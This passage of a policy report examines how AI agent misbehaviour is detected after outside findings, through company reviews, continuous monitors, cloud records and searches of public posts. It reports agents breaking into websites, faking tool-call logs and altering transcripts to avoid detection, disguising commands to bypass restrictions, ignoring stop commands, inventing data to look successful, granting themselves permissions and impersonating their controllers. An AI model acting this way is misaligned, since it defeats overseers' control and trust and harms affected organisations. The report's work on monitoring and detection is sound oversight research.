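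By October 1, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations and was examining about 50 petabytes of data. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the review to take months. On October 1, the firm Asymmetric Security said it had found 55 more websites that OpenAI's agents had probed between March and September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI’s runaway agents covered their tracks while targeting govt websites* (2026) reports that the firm's investigation took 48 hours and used only public data.

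| Date | OpenAI's account | What others reported |
|---|---|---|
| July 28 to August 4 | Nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, but a few other accounts accessed | Irregular and the AI Security Institute each told OpenAI about cases in their own tests |
| September 4 to 9 | Confirmed the wiki episode | About 17,000 posts on the wiki, then at least 12 more sites |
| September 25 | Unexpected use of SEC and Census Bureau data | A failed attack on an Education Department site, and activity on other federal and state sites that was not always clearly OpenAI's |
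| October 1 | More than 100 organizations notified | 55 more websites |

Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that OpenAI notified four Australian government bodies. One case involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face incident. Asymmetric Security found that agents had also looked for health and prescription figures from an Australian statistics agency, apparently because their task was to research public data.

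On November 16, California sued OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in tests and had made only 27 of those cases public. The state also says that agents got into a foreign government's databases containing health information, which may refer to the Medicare case. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denied that it systematically neglects safety and said the suit singles it out for a problem all large developers share. No court has ruled on the state's figures.

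OpenAI's statement of July 28 concerned only activity as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face, and most of what outsiders found was less serious, so these reports do not prove the statement false. But it would have badly misled a reader who took it to mean that little else had happened. The counts are also hard to compare, because one organization may have several websites and one incident may involve several organizations. Some of the 55 sites may belong to organizations that OpenAI had already notified. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal had asked OpenAI for a full list of incidents and of the websites its agents used (Blumenthal, 2026), which would have made such comparisons possible.

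Outsiders' lists can also help estimate how many cases a company missed. Suppose a company's review identifies 100 affected websites and outsiders separately find 55, of which 44 (80%) are already on the company's list. If the company found the same share of all affected sites, the total would be about 125. The true total is probably higher, because both groups can more easily spot sites that keep public records of visits. OpenAI could publish the overlap between its list and the outsiders' lists without naming any organization.

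This kind of check works only where agents leave public traces, such as a wiki's edit history, so it would miss an approval log altered inside a customer's system.

### Continuous monitoring

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that runs continuously instead of waiting for a new finding. It reads OpenAI staff's sessions with coding agents, including what the agent saw, its written reasoning and its actions. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI built the monitor partly because many of the behaviors it looks for tend to appear only in long, realistic sessions with many tools, and are hard to find before release.

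By March, the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, with none at the highest level. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 50 million, that is one moderate alert per 20,000 to 50,000 sessions. The agents had, for example, disguised commands to get past restrictions and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had seen no evidence that they had motives beyond finishing their tasks.

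The monitor is much faster than a retrospective review. OpenAI's staff examined the more serious alerts within about 30 minutes, while Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. The AI Security Institute also found its problem quickly. It started its test on July 25, noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour.

The clean result at the highest level covered only staff's coding sessions. OpenAI's agents began probing outside websites the same month, according to Asymmetric Security. OpenAI did not run its monitors of written reasoning on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Its upgraded monitoring could have flagged the break-in more than a day in advance.

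Alerts are also useful only if staff interpret them correctly. The California suit says that on June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents searching for weaknesses in their test environment, and that OpenAI thought this was part of the test and continued. Casar describes that alert and another on July 5, after which OpenAI also continued testing. OpenAI has since told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

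Retrospective reviews and monitors can improve each other. OpenAI used what it learned from the Hugging Face investigation to improve its monitors' recall for the same types of behavior, then applied them to old training and test records. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI also replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, to see whether new safeguards would stop it. The safeguards caught far more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI rated what they missed as low in severity. A developer that receives an outside finding could likewise add the behavior to its monitor and run the updated monitor on the records it still has.

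### Whose records the companies searched

Nearly all the records in these reviews came from the companies' own tests, training and staff.

| Search | Records | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Cybersecurity tests | 141,006 runs |
| Anthropic, after the fourth incident | Tests, training and other internal logs | About 481 million transcripts |
| OpenAI, from July | Training and tests | About 50 petabytes |
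| OpenAI's monitor, to March | Staff's coding sessions | Tens of millions of sessions |

A company can examine such records without intruding much on anyone's privacy. Anthropic published a lightly edited transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR will have at least eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. But the models had collected real people's data during the tests, and in July Anthropic withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organizations. Anthropic could not show customers' conversations to outsiders as freely as these records.

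OpenAI gave its outside investigators less time and a narrower scope. Casar writes that they had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. They therefore could not study the first use of the message board in May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo Research's newer agreement with OpenAI limits it to models and training periods agreed in advance and allows OpenAI to withhold some material.

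The companies also had unusually complete records, because no customer had refused permission or asked for zero data retention and no cloud provider held the logs. Both reviews still missed cases at first, so a search of customer traffic is likely to miss more. Some records may also be wrong. According to Casar's letter, the outside investigators found OpenAI agents faking records of their tool calls and trying to alter transcripts to avoid detection. A reviewer should therefore compare transcripts with logs that the agents cannot edit, such as a record of network connections.

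Contracts and follow-up with customers would probably delay a search of customer traffic more than the volume of data would. Anthropic's second scan covered 24 times as many transcripts as the 20 million sessions that the hypothetical developer may search. If software flagged the same 1.9% of those sessions, a judge model would have to read about 380,000. Anthropic could begin reading its own test transcripts two days after OpenAI's disclosure because it needed nobody else's permission.

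### No published search of customer traffic

As of mid-November 2026, no developer appears to have published a search of customer traffic prompted by an outside finding. OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT conversations examined real users' records, but to answer the company's own research questions. Another company's disclosure prompted Anthropic's July review, but that review covered only tests. A developer may have carried out such a search without announcing it, but it is also quite possible that none has, given the incentive not to look.

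Both companies have given reasons to think customers are safer than the tests suggest. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems in the July test can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's standing instructions and software. This is considerable evidence about the rate but weaker evidence about the number of cases, because customers may run a model far more often than testers do.

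Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use because customers do not normally tell Claude to carry out cyberattacks, and its products have safeguards that the tests lacked. Anthropic's later simulations weaken the first reason. Researchers gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking the limits of their environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried this in 70% of runs and Claude Mythos 5 in 59%, but Claude Mythos 5.1 never did.

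Anthropic also says it does not know how often conditions such as impossible tasks or unclear permissions arise in deployment. It could estimate this from the customer sessions it is allowed to search, by counting those in which an agent ran into a limit it had no permission to cross.

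## Use that the developer cannot see

Anthropic could make such a count only in sessions it holds. Many customers use models on another company's cloud, inside a third party's product or by running downloaded weights. In the invented example, 15 million of the 50 million sessions ran on other companies' clouds. If all 500 sessions with a refused step and an editable log came from business channels, about 214 of them ran on those clouds. The forecast for those 214 sessions would be about 26 altered logs, more than the 17 in the sessions the developer can search.

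| Where the model runs | Who may hold transcripts | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, most models | Only the customer | Nothing |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic's most capable models | Amazon, for up to 30 days | Nothing under the current rules |
| Google Cloud (Claude models) | Google and the customer | Nothing, according to Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry (Claude models) | Anthropic and the customer | Inputs and outputs, as with Anthropic's own interface |
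| A customer's product that uses the developer's interface | The developer for a limited time, and the customer | Inputs and outputs, but not what happened afterward |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Nothing |

### Other companies' clouds

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to many developers' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* explains that a developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the software into an account that the Bedrock team runs. The developer can't open that account, so it can't see logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers. AWS usually has no transcripts to search either, because Bedrock does not store inputs and outputs by default, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

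Anthropic's most capable models were briefly an exception. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic. Anthropic kept this data for 30 days, and people could review it. With every earlier model on Bedrock, the data had stayed inside AWS. *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, from the security consultancy Securosis, objects that regulated companies and European organizations chose Bedrock because of that guarantee.

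AWS has since changed the arrangement. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now states that AWS stores and processes the retained material and does not share it with developers. AWS's *Data retention* marks the sharing setting as a legacy option and describes another setting under which AWS staff review content. Customers who qualify for Anthropic's new enterprise safeguards can have zero data retention until December 31, 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days for automated abuse checks.

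Anthropic has therefore lost the access it gained in June, but AWS now holds records that someone could search. Securosis' objection suggests that many cloud customers are regulated companies, which are likely to require approvals, so relevant sessions may be more common among those Anthropic cannot see.

Cloud platforms such as Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud differ in who holds the records, so a developer has to check the terms for each cloud and each model, and check again when the terms change.

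### Inside a customer's product

Even when the developer stores a session, only the customer's own systems show what happened afterward.

More than one company may be between the developer and the person affected. An insurer might buy claims software from a vendor, and the vendor's software might call the model through Amazon Bedrock. The developer would then know neither the insurer nor the vendor. To warn the insurer, it would have to ask AWS to contact the vendor and rely on the vendor to pass the warning on.

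### Downloaded weights

When someone runs an open-weight model, a transcript exists only if that person saved one. The developer usually doesn't know who the person is, so it has nobody to ask for a log.

The developer can't count sessions either. It may know how often people downloaded the files from its own page, but one download could lead to a million sessions or none, and people also pass copies to each other. Without a session count, the developer can't forecast how many cases to expect. If it finds no cases in the traffic it does see, it also can't use that result to set an upper limit on the number of cases in the rest.

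Fixing the behavior is also harder when the weights are public. A developer that runs its own model can replace it for every customer at once, but published weights keep working after the developer releases a corrected version, and users don't have to report whether they have switched. Some users will have trained their copy further and would have to repeat that work on the new version.

After an outside finding, open weights let anyone rerun the test on exactly the same model and read its full written reasoning, which companies often hide. A hospital that runs its own copy can replay its own sessions without sending patient records to anyone. A cloud company that hosts the weights can at least count sessions. If the developer also offers the model through its own app, it can search that traffic, though the app's users probably differ from people who set up their own servers.

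### Asking others to run the search

A developer that cannot see the sessions can send its detector to the companies that hold them. It would send the search description, the prompt for the judge model and a set of transcripts with known answers. Recall and precision vary with the judge model, so each company would have to measure them again. Each company would then report how many sessions it searched, the dates they came from, how many it flagged and how many of those human reviewers confirmed, without sending any transcripts.

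AWS already has some of the tools for such a search. It may use automated checks to detect activity that violates its own rules or those of the models' developers. These checks are meant to catch abuse by customers, so AWS would need terms that clearly allow a search for the model's own misconduct. It would also need records to search past sessions. For most models it could run the detector only on new sessions, but for Anthropic's most capable models it could look back 30 days.

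In the invented example, the developer searched its own records and found nothing, but there could still be up to about 19 altered logs in the 35 million business and cloud sessions. If the cloud providers searched their 15 million sessions with the same recall and also found nothing, that upper limit would fall to about eight.

Customers can search better than a cloud provider because they can compare an altered log with a backup. They need a judge model they are allowed to use, someone to read the matches, and stored transcripts that include tool calls. Large banks probably have all of these, and a small firm may have none. A customer that finds a problem may prefer not to report it. Suppose 40 customers with the risky setup are asked to search, ten reply, and none of the ten found a case. Even if those ten searched perfectly and are typical, up to about a quarter of customers with this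 setup could still have an agent that alters logs.

No cloud provider appears to have published such a search, and no developer appears to have asked its customers to run a shared detector after an outside finding. The closest example is Anthropic's planned safeguards, which would send customers automated warnings. A developer's contracts could require customers to report how many such warnings they confirmed.

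### Reports from users and customers

User reports need less cooperation because the person affected sends the evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare them to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators can't verify every report, but the reports can still alert them to a problem. An AI developer would need a form on which to ask for the transcript, the model's name and version, and the instructions the agent received. For an open-weight model, the developer would also have to ask whether anyone had modified the copy.

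Some users report problems in public instead. In July 2025, a user posted on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted a database, and the attention forced Replit to update the agent. A developer that sees such a post can ask the user for the full session, check it against any records it has, and add it to the transcripts it uses to measure recall.

### How the Centre searched public transcripts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X systematically for such posts, a form of open-source intelligence, which is evidence gathered from publicly available material. Their study for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience covered October 12, 2025, to March 12, 2026. To collect posts, the researchers expanded 175 basic terms, such as "sabotage" and "without permission", into more than 1,000 variants, and they also searched for expressions of alarm about AI. A cheap model screened the posts, and 183,420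 passed. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 895 of these a score of 5 or more out of 9. Software then combined posts that seemed to describe the same event, and the researchers checked every group of three or more by hand, which left 698 incidents.

The abstract calls the 183,420 posts transcripts, but the cheap model had kept any post that might be relevant, and fewer than 1 in 200 reached a score of 5. The last stage mattered because some stories spread widely. For example, 112 of the 895 posts were about a single case in which an agent deleted a user's emails. The software also wrongly merged six separate cases of Claude deleting data, which the researchers then split.

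The scoring rule measures the strength of the evidence more than the amount of damage, which has a separate score.

| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Nothing relevant, an ordinary error, or a claim without evidence | Not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation is still plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence, with scheming more plausible than an innocent explanation, but the act is minor, the evidence partial or the source somewhat doubtful | 516 |
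| 6 | Strong evidence of an act that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a skeptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | The same, but more severe or more clearly strategic, or both against the user's wishes and concealed | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of a serious, strategic and concealed act | 0 |

The only incident that scored 8 was the agent's attack on the matplotlib maintainer. Posts without a transcript were supposed to score 0, but at least one, about an agent that published harmful packages to a public software library, was counted anyway. The count also uses "scheming" broadly, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction can qualify.

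### Why the count rose

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. To check whether people were just talking about the subject more, they compared this with the number of posts that passed screening, which rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. Over the whole period, incidents grew by about 47% a month. After the researchers controlled for both kinds of discussion, the growth was still statistically significant, at a rate equivalent to about 27% a month.

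More discussion therefore doesn't explain the whole rise, but more use of agents might. OpenClaw and several models designed for agent work came out during those five months. If the number of agent sessions also grew 4.9-fold, the rate per session would not have changed. The researchers list wider use, more capable models, changes in the models' tendencies and changes in what people report as possible causes, but they can't separate these causes with their data. Developers could separate them, at least for their own models, because they can count the sessions they run.

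The same difficulty affects the newer figures. The Centre's Loss of Control Observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 since the start of the year, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face became public in July and may have made people more willing to post about their own agents. Reading the July figure as a doubling of misbehavior assumes that neither use nor reporting changed much.

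### What reaches X and what does not

Most of this year's cases came from software developers using AI at work, Eastern Eye (2026) reports. Nurses, accountants and claims clerks are less likely to post screenshots of a terminal, and their employers may forbid posting them. Users also have to recognize the behavior as unusual and find it interesting enough to share. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched no other site, though they expect Reddit to contain many cases.

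When an outside finding concerns hidden misbehavior, the most serious bias in public posts is that they record only the cases where the user caught the agent. Suppose the forecast of 60 altered logs is right, a quarter of the affected customers notice, and 1 in 20 of those posts a screenshot. The expected number of posts is then 0.75, and the chance of no posts is about 47%. A search of X that found nothing would be very weak evidence about whether the 60 cases had occurred.

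The researchers also acknowledge that some misleading posts could have passed their checks. The most harmful incidents were among the hardest to attribute to scheming, because confusion could explain most of them equally well.

### Comparing a public case with a laboratory finding

The study can show that something close to a tested behavior has happened outside a test, but how close must be judged case by case.

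| Tested behavior | Similar case on X | What the case leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A model keeps working after a shutdown notice | An OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails and ignored several commands to stop | Whether it put its task ahead of the commands or failed to process them |
| An agent fakes an experiment's results because it objects to the experiment | An agent called CofounderGPT invented data to make a bug look fixed, "so you'd stop being angry" | Whether an agent would do this to defeat a decision it opposes |
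| An agent alters a record of a refused approval | A Gemini agent edited a settings file to give itself permission to change other files | Whether anyone had considered and refused that permission |

Other cases collected by the Observatory are closer to the invented finding. Some AI systems posed as the people who controlled them and imitated their writing style to grant themselves permission, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă*. These reports would make it hard for a developer whose model had altered approvals in a test to attribute that behavior to the test alone. If one of the reports involved the developer's own model and the user could supply the session, the developer would have a confirmed case and grounds for a full review.

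The study can't show how often a behavior occurs, because nobody knows how many sessions the posts came from. It can't be used to rank models either, since a popular model will produce more posts. The researchers searched for open-weight models by name, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, but did not break down the 698 incidents by model. In one case, an agent running on Kimi, whose weights Moonshot AI publishes, failed to start Claude Opus as instructed and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. It is unclear from the summary whether Moonshot or the user was running the model.

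Some misaligned behaviors found in the laboratory could never appear in a search of deployment traffic. The researchers found no case of a model deliberately underperforming on a test or pretending to share its developer's values during training. They think this is because these behaviors make sense only when someone is testing or training the model.

### Paying outsiders to keep watching

The AI Security Institute funds the Observatory and paid for the study. Outsiders can do this work without a developer's permission, but they need continuing access to posts, a model to score them, and people to check unusual cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues want to combine public posts with developers' internal data, which would require developers' cooperation but could supply the missing rates.

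News reports and incident databases don't replace this work. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the public AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news coverage, added 148 incidents of all kinds between May and July 2026. The Observatory counted 464 in June and July. Because the two define incidents differently, the comparison mainly shows that many agent failures never become news. Știrile ProTV describes the Observatory's figures as partial but says no other comprehensive public monitoring exists.

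According to the news site Arab48, the Observatory wants companies to report minor cases and near misses, and wants the UK government to require them to monitor for and report serious incidents. That would help with closed models. A reporting rule for developers would add little for open-weight models, because developers cannot see how the models are used when others run them. The companies that run those models would have to report as well.

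### Replaying public chats

Outsiders can also estimate how a model would behave in ordinary conversations without any records of its real use. Sheahan and Carroll tested this in June 2026 by having five OpenAI models replay about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Their predictions for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were within a factor of about three on average, but errors were about 37 times larger for the failures most closely tied to agents.

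The errors varied widely around the average. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 conversations could mean a real rate anywhere from about one to about 110. Private data reduced the error but did not eliminate it. In the related study by Williams and colleagues, the typical error was 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44-fold with the public WildChat dataset. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

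The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold that Sheahan and Carroll also give for eight kinds of misalignment, six of which are the ones tied to agents. An error can't be smaller than onefold, so an ordinary average could not produce both numbers. Sheahan and Carroll may have averaged in different ways, but they do not explain the difference. The direction of the gap is credible because old chats contain little agent work, but its size is uncertain.

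Replaying WildChat with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking, a failure specific to that model, at a rate similar to that in real use, although the old conversations came from models that had not shown it. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, so the researchers repeated the judging without it. The average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognize without knowing what the model was unsure about.

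The sampled conversations are a poor test of most outside findings about agents. About 67% had two user messages or fewer, and 3% were a single greeting, so they don't resemble a claims department with a reviewer and an editable log. If 100,000 replays produced no altered log, that would be almost no evidence, because the model probably never had a log to alter. The same number of replays would be useful evidence about a finding that a chatbot misleads people in conversation, since a failure that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

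Public chats also let outsiders compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that Anthropic researchers had also tested with Petri, their ranking matched Petri's on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Petri's scenarios are meant to provoke serious misbehavior, so the agreement might mean that ordinary chats also give some indication of it. Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that both rankings mostly reflect common failures, such as handling uncertainty poorly. The judge may also have favored other OpenAI models. Using o3 instead changed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

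Replay is particularly useful for open-weight models, because outsiders can run them at any scale and show the judge their full reasoning. To learn much about agents, researchers would need a newer collection of long sessions with tools, from people who agreed to publish them. Sheahan and Carroll ask AI companies to help build such collections and check them against private traffic. Williams and colleagues say that WildChat may predict the behavior of other companies' models less well, because its conversations were with OpenAI's models, and they encourage those companies to test it. Each company would have to run that test on its own records, and no complete record exists for models that people run themselves.
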